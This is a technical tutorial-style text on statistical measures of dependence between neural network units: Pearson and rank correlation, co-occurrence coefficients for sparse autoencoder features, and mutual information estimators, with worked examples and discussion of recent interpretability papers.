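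Extreme values also make the standard error misleading. Suppose two units each have one value of 100 among 1,000 samples, at positions chosen independently. The positions have a 1 in 1,000 chance of coinciding, in which case r is about 0.91. Otherwise, r is close to zero. The root mean square of r is still 1/√n, or about 0.03, but r no longer follows a bell curve. Among 18,336 such pairs, about 18 would have a correlation near 0.91 by chance.

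### Very large activations in language models

Language models contain extremes comparable to a value of 100 standard deviations. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 5,000 texts (about 19.5 million tokens) through 24 openly available models. They looked for "massive activations", defined in earlier work as values above 100 in size that are also more than 1,000 times the median size in the same token's vector, and found them in 20 of the models. The largest value in Gemma-3-27b-it was 696,320, in a vector whose median size was 31.2.

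Three of the four exceptions were models from the Qwen3.5 family, whose activations are small throughout. The fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had a peak of 7,968 but fell short of the ratio because the other values in the vector were large too. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size. The extent to which extreme values can affect a correlation therefore depends a good deal on the model.

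The ratios cannot be used directly as the a in the formula above, because Chen and colleagues compare a value with the other components of the same token's vector, whereas r depends on how a unit's value on one token compares with its values on other tokens. A component that was equally large on every token would have a huge ratio but cause no problem for r. However, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes massive activations as a property of a few tokens, whose values rise several hundredfold within one layer. According to *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026), massive activations in language models often appear in fixed dimensions on tokens that carry little information. When Chen and colleagues repeated their scan on random subsets of 1,000 texts in four models, the size of the peak varied by about 10% at most. Collecting more texts does not help when the extreme values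 are stable and confined to fixed dimensions on a few tokens.

Several components may also become extreme together. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to a single channel in the input to one feedforward network, at a position fixed for each model. Once that channel's value is large enough, the network's output approaches a mixture of a few columns of its weight matrix. The affected components would then grow in magnitude in fairly fixed proportions on the same tokens, and their correlation would approach 1 or −1 whatever their values on other tokens. This is an inference from the mechanism, since the study does not report correlations.

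In 22 of the 24 models, the largest value was in the hidden state. The risk is therefore greatest for researchers who count the components of the hidden state as neurons, as Zheng and colleagues do. It is smaller for those who record the widened vector inside the feedforward network, as Dravid and colleagues do, though skewed values occur there too.

Two components that become extreme on the same tokens really are dependent, and the effect may matter. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, find that the growth of massive activations in pretraining closely follows the model's resistance to small adversarial changes in its token embeddings. However, a correlation driven by these extreme values does not describe ordinary tokens. Since r is the average of the products of two standardised columns, a researcher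 can list the largest products and see how much of the total they supply. If a thousandth of the tokens supply most of it, the researcher should report the correlation both with and without them.

### The reasons researchers give for choosing r

*Functional Network*, *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks* and *Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks* all build their graphs from r and give reasons for choosing it. These reasons overlap, but some are sounder than others.

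One reason for using r is convention. *Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks* adopts it "following conventions in neuroscience and connectomics", and Songdechakraiwut and Wu point to its wide use for maps of connections between brain regions. A shared measure makes results easier to compare. But a brain scanner's signal from one region pools the activity of a very large number of neurons, which tends to smooth out its distribution, whereas a single artificial unit may be zero on most inputs and very large on a few. Using r for artificial units therefore needs its own justification. Songdechakraiwut and Wu add that r detects synchrony between brain regions, but synchrony is a relation in time, and in their networks r can only detect that two units respond to the same images.

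The second reason, ease of interpretation, is only partly sound. *Functional Network* and Songdechakraiwut and Wu both note that r runs from −1 to 1 and that values further from zero mean a stronger relationship. This is true of linear relationships, but after a ReLU the negative half of the scale may not be fully reachable. All three papers also use the absolute value of r as the strength of a connection, which puts positive and negative correlations on one scale. Under the normal model above, two units with perfectly opposed pre-activations would get a strength of 0.47, the same as two units whose pre-activations have a correlation of only about 0.54. A graph that keeps only the strongest connections would therefore favour units that respond alike over units that oppose each other.

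The strongest argument for Pearson's r is that it is easy to compute, at least compared with some alternatives. *Functional Network* rejects mutual information because estimates of it are inaccurate, and partial correlation because it is hard to estimate for a large number of neurons. Both problems are real, but ease of computation is no reason to prefer r to rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values. Rank correlation requires sorting each unit's values once and then computing the same matrix product on the ranks. For a layer of several hundred units, the sorting adds little computation.

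### When "independent" means "below a threshold"

The difference between weak correlation and independence matters most when software describes statistics in words. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Manifestation Unit Protocol, a format for storing statistics about a network's components so that people can query them in ordinary language. Each record has separate fields for information including the component's name, the concepts it responds to and its relationships with other components. A language model uses the stored values to answer questions such as which filters respond to dogs.

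The relationship field uses Pearson's r. In their image networks, Chouman and colleagues call a pair "synergistic" if r is above 0.7, "antagonistic" if it is below −0.5 and "independent" otherwise. They computed r over 1,000 face images for the 512 latent dimensions of an image generator, and over 10,000 small photographs for the 224 filters of a classifier. They state that the labels describe statistical co-activation, not causal mechanisms. This is correct, but "independent" is inaccurate even as a statistical description.

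If two filters have an r of 0.69 over the 10,000 photographs, a linear prediction from one accounts for 48% of the variance of the other, and the correlation is 69 standard errors from zero. This is overwhelming evidence of dependence, yet the pair gets the label "independent". The neuron with a bias of −2 also gets this label, although its correlation with its only input is 0.30. Two units that have a correlation of 0.5 because they both respond more strongly to the same class of image would get it too.

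The labels can even conflict with each other. In one published sample record, dimension 63 of the image generator has correlations above 0.9 with 156 other dimensions, some of which are described as redundant with it. If two units each have a correlation of 0.9 with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least 2 × 0.81 − 1 = 0.62. Two dimensions could therefore both be nearly redundant with dimension 63, yet have a correlation of 0.65 with each other and count as independent. Absence from a record is not good evidence of independence either, because each record lists only the ten partners with the largest absolute correlations. At least 146 of the 156 dimensions are therefore missing from the list for dimension 63.

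A separate problem is that some pairs of filters cannot reach the threshold for "antagonistic". The classifier's values are averages of post-ReLU maps, so they are never negative and the general limit on negative correlations applies. The limit hardly matters for a filter that is always active. For example, the filter in another sample record has a mean of 0.128 and a standard deviation of 0.048, which allows correlations down to −1. But if two filters both have means below about 0.7 times their standard deviations, their correlation cannot reach −0.5, so they count as independent even if they never respond to the same image.

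Chouman and colleagues support other parts of the protocol with interventions. Amplifying eight filters retrieved for a target class changed the classifier's prediction to that class in 76% of trials, compared with 7% for randomly chosen filters. Setting the retrieved filters to zero lowered accuracy on their class by 38 percentage points, compared with 4 points for random ones. But they selected these filters by how strongly each responds to a class, so the results do not test the relationship labels. In GPT-2, including the relationship field improved retrieval of attention heads that earlier work had identified as important for one task. This suggests that the correlations carry useful information, but it is not evidence that pairs between the two thresholds are independent.

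A label such as "no strong linear correlation on these images" would be accurate for most of the middle range. To claim almost no linear association, a researcher would need a confidence interval close to zero, for example within ±0.05, which 10,000 independent images can provide. Even that would not establish that the units are independent. Establishing independence requires a measure that is zero only when the units are independent, and enough samples to detect the departures that matter.

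## Rank correlation and co-occurrence measures for sparse units

Rank correlation does not assume a linear relationship, as Pearson correlation does, and it is less sensitive to extreme values. It works well for units whose values vary on most samples, but if a unit is zero on 99% of samples, almost all of its ranks are tied. It is then simpler to record only whether each unit is on or off and count how often two units are on together.

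### Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients

Spearman's coefficient, ρₛ, is Pearson's r computed on ranks. A researcher replaces each unit's lowest value with 1, the next lowest with 2, and so on, and gives equal values (ties) the average of the ranks they occupy. Without ties, the formula simplifies to

ρₛ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two units' ranks on sample i.

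Kendall's coefficient, τ, compares the samples two at a time. A pair of samples is concordant if both units have their higher value on the same sample, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose one unit has the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on five inputs, and another has 2, 1, 4, 3 and 10. The second unit's ranks are 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, so the squared rank differences add up to 4 and Spearman's ρₛ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Eight of the ten pairs of inputs are concordant and two are discordant, so Kendall's τ is 0.6. Changing the 10 to 10,000 affects neither coefficient, because the ranks stay the same.

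For jointly normal units with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, Spearman's ρₛ is 0.48 and Kendall's τ is 0.33, so a cutoff chosen for one coefficient does not suit the other. Kendall's τ takes much longer to compute because it needs separate work for every pair of units, while Spearman's ρₛ needs only a single matrix product for all pairs. This makes τ impractical for the hundreds of millions of pairs in a model like GPT-2 small.

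Neither coefficient assumes a particular distribution for either unit. Both equal 1 whenever one unit always rises with the other, however curved the relationship. But both can be zero when the relationship changes direction, as in the earlier example where V is the absolute value of U. Hod and colleagues chose Spearman's coefficient because networks are nonlinear and they saw no particular reason to expect linear associations between neurons. That is a good reason not to assume linearity, but there is also no general reason to expect the associations to be monotonic.

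The GELU is not monotonic. Its output falls as the pre-activation increases to about −0.75, then rises. A pre-activation of −4 therefore gives a higher output, and a higher rank, than one of −1. For neurons with strongly negative pre-activations on most tokens, this may reverse a large part of the rank order. Ranking the pre-activations instead avoids the reversal.

### What remains when most values are zero

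A ReLU never reverses the order of two values, but it maps all negative values to zero, which creates ties. Kendall's τ-b is the usual version of τ for data with ties. It divides C − D, the number of concordant sample pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, by √(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs not tied in the first and second unit.

Ties lower both Spearman's ρₛ and Kendall's τ-b, even when the relationship is monotonic. For the earlier neuron with a bias of −2 and a standard normal input, the pre-activation has a rank correlation of 1 with the input. After the ReLU, ρₛ is 0.26 and τ-b is 0.21. Both are lower than the Pearson correlation of 0.30, so switching to ranks doesn't solve the problem.

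Ties also remove most of the information about how strongly a unit fires. If a unit fires on 1% of samples, 98% of all pairs of samples are tied at zero. Of the remaining pairs, 99.5% compare a sample on which the unit fires with one on which it doesn't, and only 0.5% compare two samples on which it fires. More than 99.99% of the variance of the ranks comes from whether the unit fires, so differences in strength can shift Spearman's coefficient between two such units by little more than 0.01. For a unit that fires on half of the samples, about 14% of the variance of the ranks comes from differences in strength.

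If each unit takes only the values 0 and 1, Pearson's r, Spearman's coefficient and τ-b all equal the phi coefficient. For very sparse units, rank correlation is therefore close to phi, which can be computed from counts alone.

### Five measures from the same four counts

The counts form a two-by-two table:

| | B on | B off |
|---|---|---|
| A on | a | b |
| A off | c | d |

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2025) compares five measures computable from such a table. Suppose unit A fires on 100 of 10,000 samples, and B fires on all of those and on 900 others. Then a is 100, b is 0, c is 900 and d is 9,000. If instead two independent units each fire on 1% of the samples, the expected counts are 1, 99, 99 and 9,801. The table gives each measure's value for these two cases and for two independent units that each fire on half of the samples.

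| Measure | Definition | A (1%) always fires with B (10%) | Independent, 1% each | Independent, 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | (ad − bc) / √((a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)) | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard | a / (a+b+c) | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.33 |
| Dice | 2a / (2a+b+c) | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Overlap | a / min(a+b, a+c) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Simple matching | (a+d) / (a+b+c+d) | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The simple matching coefficient gives the independent 1% pair a higher score than the pair in which A never fires without B, because it counts joint silence as agreement and two rare units are silent together on almost all samples. Jaccard, Dice and overlap leave out d. Phi uses d only to work out how often the units would fire together by chance. Adding 90,000 samples on which neither A nor B fires raises simple matching from 0.91 to 0.99 and phi only from 0.30 to 0.31, and leaves the other three measures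 unchanged.

Unequal firing rates limit how high phi, Jaccard and Dice can be. A unit that fires on 1% of samples cannot have a phi above 0.30 with one that fires on 10%, so A and B have the highest value possible for their rates. A researcher who keeps only pairs with a phi above 0.5 would discard them, although B fires whenever A does. The overlap coefficient can still reach 1 for such pairs, because it divides the number of samples on which both units fire by the number on which the rarer unit fires. However, a unit that fires on 60% of samples has an expected overlap of 0.6 with any rarer unit that is independent of it, so units that are nearly always on appear related to every other unit.

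These properties make the measures suitable for different questions:

- Phi shows whether two units fire together more or less often than their separate rates predict. It is the only one of the five that is zero exactly when the on/off states are independent.
- Jaccard and Dice show how much of the two units' activity is shared, which makes them useful for finding near-duplicates. Dice equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is Jaccard, so the two always rank pairs in the same order.
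- Overlap shows whether one unit fires only when the other does, as a unit for dogs might fire only when a unit for animals is active.
- Simple matching shows how often two units are in the same state. It is useful when silence is as informative as firing, which is rarely so for sparse units.

The Dice coefficient also appears as the F1 score. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial data, treats each component of a sparse autoencoder as a detector for one known feature and uses F1 to measure its accuracy. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. This is the Dice coefficient between the detector and the feature. It combines precision (the share of the detector's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects), while the overlap coefficient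 is the larger of the two.

### The on/off threshold

Studies of sparse-autoencoder features use different thresholds for counting a unit as active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count any value above 0, an obvious threshold for a ReLU unit. Li, Michaud and colleagues require a value above 1, and Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, uses 10⁻⁸. With this last threshold, the autoencoder units in Plascencia's experiment were active about 10 to 28 times as often as the features that generated the data. Those features had strengths between 1 and 2 when active, so a higher threshold might have excluded many weak activations and lowered the ratio.

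Changing the threshold changes the measured dependence even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate firing patterns by drawing a normally distributed value for each feature, with chosen correlations between features, and letting a feature fire if its value exceeds a threshold. Suppose two such values have a correlation of 0.5. If each feature fires on half of the samples, phi is 0.33. If each fires on 1%, phi is only 0.12, even though the two fire together about 13 times as often as independent features would. A drop in phi at a higher threshold therefore doesn't show that the units are related only through their weak activations. The tetrachoric correlation estimates the original correlation of 0.5 from the four counts, but it assumes that the values were jointly normal before thresholding.

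On/off measures also ignore how strongly units fire. Suppose two units always fire together, on 1% of samples, and their strengths when active are independent and exponentially distributed. Phi is 1, but Pearson's r between their activations is 0.50. Here r is more relevant for pruning, because one unit's strength would not predict the other's. Researchers using phi can recover some of this information by also correlating the strengths across samples where both units fire, if there are enough such samples. Two independent units that each fire on 1% of 100,000 tokens would fire together on only about ten.

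The length of text that counts as one sample matters as much as the threshold. Li, Michaud and colleagues counted two features as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. A feature that fires independently on 1% of tokens would appear in 92% of these blocks, and one that fires on 0.1% would appear in 23%. Real features are more concentrated in particular texts, which lowers these shares, but a feature that is rare per token can still be common per block. Jaccard or overlap values computed per block are therefore not comparable with those computed per token.

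### How recent studies use co-occurrence

Some studies use on/off states but none of the five measures. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) records whether each feature fired on each sample, then scores pairs by normalised mutual information, which measures how far one feature's state reduces uncertainty about the other's. It keeps the top 1% of pairs and obtains 814 groups of features from them. Mutual information has no sign, so two features that fire together less often than chance would predict can also score above zero, although the score is small if the features are rare.

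*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares tokens instead of features. It measures the similarity of two tokens by counting the features active on both. Like Jaccard similarity, this count ignores features that are inactive on both tokens. But because the count is not divided by the total number of active features, tokens with many active features tend to look similar to all other tokens.

Other studies use "coactivation" for measures that also depend on activation strength. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) multiplies two features' activations on each input and sums the products, which gives a matrix ZᵀZ for all pairs. The paper describes the entries as reflecting how often two features are active together, but they also depend on how strong the activations are. One input on which both features have the value 10 contributes as much as 100 inputs on which both have the value 1. The paper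 summarises the matrix by its effective rank, a count of the independent patterns of activity it contains. The effective rank is p when p features are equally active and never fire together, and 1 when they always fire in fixed proportions.

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compute Pearson's r between features across the tokens of a single prompt. They join two features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B if r is above 0.9, then remove features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, because such features are too general. With so few tokens, this comes close to an on/off measure. If two features fire only on the same single token of a 30-token prompt, r is exactly 1. If one of them also fires equally strongly on a second token, r drops to about 0.69, which is too low to join them.

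A single shared token is weak statistical evidence of a lasting relationship, but Deng and colleagues also tested the resulting groups by intervention. When they suppressed the group for the country named in a prompt and amplified the group for another country, the model gave the other country's answer in 96% of cases on average. On a verb-transformation task, the average success rate was 48%. These results show that many of the groups affect the output, but not that every link within them reflects a direct influence.

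### Co-occurrence makes features harder to recover

All these measures describe the features a sparse autoencoder has learned, which may differ from the features the model uses. Co-occurrence is one reason they differ, so the most strongly dependent pairs may also be the ones the autoencoder represents worst.

Even a weak correlation between features can change what an autoencoder learns. In a toy experiment in *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single latent (a learned feature) on data with two orthogonal true features, f₁ and f₂. When the two fired independently, the latent learned f₁ correctly. When f₂ fired on 20% of the samples with f₁ and 10% of those without it, a phi of about 0.13, the latent also included some of f₂ unless the penalty on activity was high. When f₂ instead fired on 10% of the samples with f₁ and 20% of those without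 it, the latent included a negative amount of f₂, and a higher penalty did not help.

The cause is the squared error that training minimises. Suppose the latent fires exactly when f₁ does. The autoencoder's constant term then reproduces the average amount of f₂ on samples without f₁, and the direction that minimises the error is

f₁ + [P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | not f₁)] × f₂

The bracket is zero if the features are independent, 0.1 if they are positively correlated and −0.1 if they are negatively correlated. Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "feature hedging". It occurs when the autoencoder is too narrow. An autoencoder with one latent per feature recovered the correlated features correctly. Language models probably have more features than any autoencoder trained on them has latents. In tests on Gemma-2-2b with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much lower in wide autoencoders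 but never reached zero.

Wide autoencoders have a different problem with nested features, known as feature absorption. A latent for a general feature fails to fire on some inputs where a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a latent for cities in the United States may not fire on Detroit because a separate latent for Detroit does. This can reverse the measured relationship. In the earlier example, A fires on 1% of samples, always with B, which fires on 10%. If the latent for B stops firing whenever the latent for A fires, the overlap coefficient falls from 1 to 0, and phi falls from 0.30 to −0.03. A researcher using the overlap coefficient to find nested features would then miss this pair.

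Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, estimate how much co-occurrence their training method can tolerate. For each ordered pair of features, they compute the share of the first feature's occurrences that also contain the second. The largest such share equals the largest overlap coefficient of any pair. Their proof that the true features can be identified requires this value to be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. In an experiment with 256 features, the share of features recovered fell sharply as the largest overlap approached 1/√n, which is 0.0625. A nested pair has an overlap of 1, so the proof does not cover it. This does not show that every method must fail on nested features.

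Sparse autoencoders can fail to recover features even when those features rarely co-occur. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial features that fired independently. Three of the types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while accounting for 71% of the variance in the data. Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders on data with 256 features, some of them nested, and none recovered the full set. The typical feature's best match among the latents had a cosine similarity (a measure of agreement in direction, where 1 is perfect) of only 0.58 even without nesting, and 0.47 when every feature was in a nested pair.

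Recovery had already failed without nesting and could hardly get worse, so Plascencia's conclusion that nesting had almost no effect is weaker evidence against the harm of co-occurrence than it seems. Nesting also cut each dependent feature's firing rate from 1 in 32 samples to 1 in 1,024, so the small decline at the end of the range could be due to co-occurrence or to rarer firing. Without nesting, about eight features were active at once, compared with at most three in the experiment by Chen, Sheen and colleagues. This may help explain why recovery failed even though the features were independent.

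The experiments suggest that co-occurrence can make recovery fail where it would otherwise succeed, but it is far from the only obstacle. Before interpreting the co-occurrence between two learned features, a researcher can train autoencoders of different widths on the same activations and check whether the relationship persists. Hedging should weaken and absorption should get worse as the width grows, so a co-occurrence value that changes steadily with width is probably due in part to the autoencoder.

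## Mutual information and the problem of estimating it

The mutual information between two units is zero only if they are independent, so it can detect a relationship of any shape. Pearson and rank correlation can both be zero for units that are dependent. But mutual information is hard to estimate. Two estimators can give very different values for the same activations, especially when the units are exactly zero on many inputs or when one unit determines the other.

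### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a unit's value is. For a unit with separate possible values, such as on and off, it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2, and in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits, if they are natural. A unit that is on for half of the inputs has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that is on for 1% has only 0.08 bits, because "off" is almost always a correct guess.

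Mutual information is the average reduction in one unit's entropy from knowing the other unit's value. It has two equivalent formulas:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. The second formula compares the joint probability with the product of the individual probabilities, which it would equal if X and Y were independent. In the earlier example, two units were each active on half of the inputs and both active on 40%. Their four joint states have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, which give an entropy of 1.72 bits. Each unit's entropy is 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1.72 = 0.28 bits. For the unit U with values −1, 0 and 1 and its absolute value V, the mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is all of V's entropy, although the correlation is zero.

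For continuous values, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, use this form and give the result for two jointly normal units with correlation ρ:

I(X; Y) = −½ log(1 − ρ²)

The mutual information between two jointly Gaussian variables is 0.007 bits for a correlation of 0.1, 0.21 bits for 0.5 and 1.20 bits for 0.9, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

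Applying a one-to-one function to either unit's values leaves their mutual information unchanged. For example, taking logarithms of a positive unit's values changes its Pearson correlations with other units but not its mutual information with them. A value 100 standard deviations from the mean also gets no extra weight for being extreme. A ReLU is not one-to-one, so applying it can only lower the mutual information or leave it unchanged.

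Mutual information has no sign, so a researcher who needs the direction of a relationship has to report a correlation as well. Raw values also depend on how often units fire. If two units fire on exactly the same 1% of inputs, the mutual information between their on/off states is only 0.08 bits, less than that between two jointly normal variables with a correlation of 0.5. Normalised versions correct for this by dividing by the units' entropies.

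### Two opposed ReLU units

Suppose z is a continuous pre-activation with a distribution symmetric around zero, and two units output ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). On every input, one output is positive and the other is zero. If the first is zero, we know that the second is positive but not how large it is.

The mutual information is exactly 1 bit. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) gives a formula for a distribution that mixes several parts, where part k has probability πₖ:

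I(X; Y) = Σ πₖ I(Xₖ; Yₖ) + H(π)

The formula holds if either unit's value alone is enough to identify the part, as it is here. The two parts are "first unit positive" and "second unit positive", each with probability ½. Within each part one unit is constant, so the mutual information there is zero. The total mutual information is therefore H(π), the entropy of a fair coin, which is 1 bit.

The pre-activations z and −z have infinite mutual information because each determines the other exactly. Applying a ReLU to each reduces this to 1 bit. If z is normal, Pearson's r changes from −1 to −0.47. In this example, the on/off states contain all the information the two units share, so counting how often each of the four on/off combinations occurs is enough to measure it.

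### Binning

Mutual information is defined without assumptions about the shape of the relationship, but every practical estimator requires some assumptions about the data. The simplest, the plug-in estimator, sorts each unit's values into bins, counts the samples in every combination of bins, and puts the observed proportions into the formula for discrete variables. The bins can be equal-width or equal-frequency. Equal-frequency bins each hold the same number of samples, so only the order of a unit's values affects the estimate.

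Kraskov and colleagues identify two systematic errors in binning. One comes from treating all the values in a bin as the same, which discards information and lowers the estimate. For two jointly normal units with ρ = 0.5, splitting each at its median preserves only 0.08 of the 0.21 bits of mutual information. With 30 equal-frequency bins, the loss is less than 0.01 bits.

The other error comes from using observed shares in place of true probabilities, and on average it raises the result. To first order, the plug-in entropy of a variable with B possible bins is too low by (B − 1)/2n nats, where n is the number of independent samples. The pair has Bₓ × B_y possible cells, so its entropy is too low by more than the two separate entropies together. Combining the three terms gives an upward bias in the mutual information of

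(Bₓ − 1)(B_y − 1) / 2n nats

With 30 bins per unit and 10,000 samples, the bias is 841/20,000 nats, or about 0.06 bits. That is nearly a third of the true value for a normal pair with ρ = 0.5, which is 0.21 bits. The estimate for two independent units would also be about 0.06 bits, roughly the true value for a normal pair with ρ = 0.28. Chance variation around this figure is only about 0.003 bits, so without a correction almost every independent pair in a layer would look dependent.

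A researcher can subtract the bias given by the formula from the estimate. The formula is only the first term of a series, and Kraskov and colleagues note that this term is often insufficient and that the full series diverges for any finite sample. Subtracting the first two terms usually improves the estimate. For tokens, n should be closer to the effective sample size than to the number of tokens, so the bias is larger than the token count would suggest.

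Researchers can also estimate the bias without the formula by shuffling one unit's values across the samples and recomputing the estimate. Shuffling destroys the relationship between the two units but leaves each unit's distribution unchanged. The average estimate over many shuffles approximates the bias, and the spread shows how large a value can arise by chance. For language models, researchers should again shuffle whole texts, not single tokens.

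Subtracting the baseline can overcorrect when two units are strongly dependent, because their samples occupy fewer cells than shuffled samples do. For example, if one unit is an exact copy of the other, 30 equal-frequency bins give log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, with no upward bias, but the shuffled baseline would still be about 0.06 bits. The correction works well for weak dependence, where the bias matters most.

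A spike of exact zeros affects the two kinds of binning differently. Equal-width bins put the zeros in the lowest bin together with small positive values, so samples where the unit is off are mixed with samples where it is weakly on. Extreme values make this much worse. If z in the example of the two opposed units occasionally reaches 100 or −100, each of 30 bins is more than 3 standard deviations wide. Almost every sample then falls in the lowest bin of both units, and the estimate is close to 0 instead of 1 bit.

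Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, describe this problem in ReLU networks. Maximum activations differed by up to two orders of magnitude between layers and stages of training, so if the bins spanned one range for the whole network, all of a layer's values could fall in the lowest bin. They instead set the bin boundaries within each layer so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values.

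Equal-frequency bins cannot meaningfully divide a large group of identical values. If a unit is zero on 90% of the samples, 27 of its 30 bins would have to contain only zeros. If the software merges those bins, it leaves one bin for zero and three for positive values, which is reasonable. If it instead breaks ties by row order, it spreads the zeros over 27 bins according to their position in the dataset. Because it orders every unit's zeros in the same way, two independent units that are both mostly zero appear to share more than 3 bits of information. It is safer to give exact zero its own bin and divide only the positive values.

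### Nearest-neighbour distances

Kraskov and colleagues avoid fixed bins by using the distances between samples. Their first algorithm treats the two units' values on each input as a point in a plane and works as follows:

1. For each point, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two points is the larger of their differences in x and in y.
2. Count the other points whose x value is strictly closer than this distance, nₓ, and those whose y value is, n_y.
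3. Average over all points and compute I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩.

Here N is the number of samples, the angle brackets mean an average, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The method compares the number of points in a small square with the number that independence would predict from the vertical and horizontal strips through it. With 1,000 samples and k = 3, a point whose strips each hold 50 others contributes about zero. If each strip holds 10 others, the square contains more points than independence would predict, and the contribution is 4.5 bits.

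The main assumption is that the density is roughly constant within each small square. This is often reasonable because the squares shrink where samples are plentiful. *Evaluation of mutual information estimators on nonlinear dynamic systems* (2008) likens a large k to a small number of bins, although there is no fixed conversion between the two because the neighbourhoods vary in size.

In simulations by Kraskov and colleagues, the estimates averaged zero for independent variables with every distribution they tried, though they could not prove that this always holds. Except with very large samples, the systematic errors for correlated normal pairs were about a tenth of those of the best earlier method, which used adaptive bins. They recommend a k of 2 to 4 for measuring mutual information and a much larger k for testing independence, because a large k reduces random error and systematic error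 is not a concern in that test.

Rescaling the data with a one-to-one function can change the estimate, although it does not change the mutual information. On one very skewed distribution, the algorithm failed on the raw values but worked very well on their logarithms. The algorithm also requires a separate neighbour search for every pair of units, so, like Kendall's τ, the estimate is impractical to compute for all the pairs in a model the size of GPT-2 small.

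Exact zeros can produce absurd estimates. If two independent units are each zero on 90% of 10,000 samples, both are zero on 81%. On those samples the distance to the third neighbour is zero, so no other value is strictly closer and both neighbour counts are zero. Each of these samples contributes about 16 bits, and the estimate is about 13 bits instead of 0. A second algorithm by Kraskov and colleagues also counts values at exactly that distance. It finds almost 9,000 neighbours for each unit and gives about −10 bits.

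Samples on which both units are zero cause the error. The example of two opposed ReLUs has no such samples, and the first algorithm gives the correct 1 bit. But for sparse units, they are the great majority. Estimators that compute the three entropies separately from neighbour distances do worse. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) explains that duplicates can make such an entropy estimate infinitely negative.

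Kraskov and colleagues recommend breaking ties by adding random noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ to each value. They had in mind measurements stored in 12 or 16 bits, but ties also occur in the activations of language models that run in bfloat16, a number format with only 128 distinct values between 1 and 2. Noise far smaller than the gaps between positive values should do little harm, but the researcher has to add it after converting the activations to a more precise format, or rounding may remove it.

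### Estimators for mixtures of zeros and positive values

A ReLU unit's output has a mixed distribution, with a spike at zero and a continuous spread above it. Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2017) designed an estimator for such distributions in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures*. They point out that a mixed variable's mutual information with another variable is well defined, but its entropy is not. Their estimator therefore averages the logarithm of the ratio of the joint distribution to the product of the marginal distributions, without computing any entropies.

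Unlike Kraskov's method, this one replaces k when a sample's k-th neighbour is at distance zero, using the number of other samples that have exactly the same pair of values. It also counts ties in both strips. For the two independent units, k becomes about 8,100, and each strip holds about 9,000 samples. Under independence, the expected number of samples with both values zero is 9,000 × 9,000 / 10,000 = 8,100, so the contribution is zero, as it should be.

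Gao and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, if k also grows but much more slowly. The proof requires the number of spikes and the mutual information to be finite. In one test, they drew half of the samples from a normal pair with ρ = 0.9 and half from a pair that took the values 1 and −1 and agreed 90% of the time. The mixture formula gives a true value of 1 + ½ × 1.20 + ½ × 0.53 = 1.86 bits. Only the new estimator's error fell as the sample grew. They also tried adding noise before using Kraskov's method. In a test with more dimensions, the results changed greatly when the noise level went from 0.5 to 0.7. That noise is billions of times larger than the amount Kraskov and colleagues recommend, so the finding is not evidence against adding very small noise.

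Another test replaced 15% of the values of a count variable with zeros, and the new estimator again performed best. This result is less convincing because the stated true value is wrong. Gao and colleagues multiply the original mutual information by 0.85 to get about 0.26 nats, which would be correct if inserted zeros could be distinguished from ordinary counts of zero. They cannot, so the true value is about 0.23 nats.

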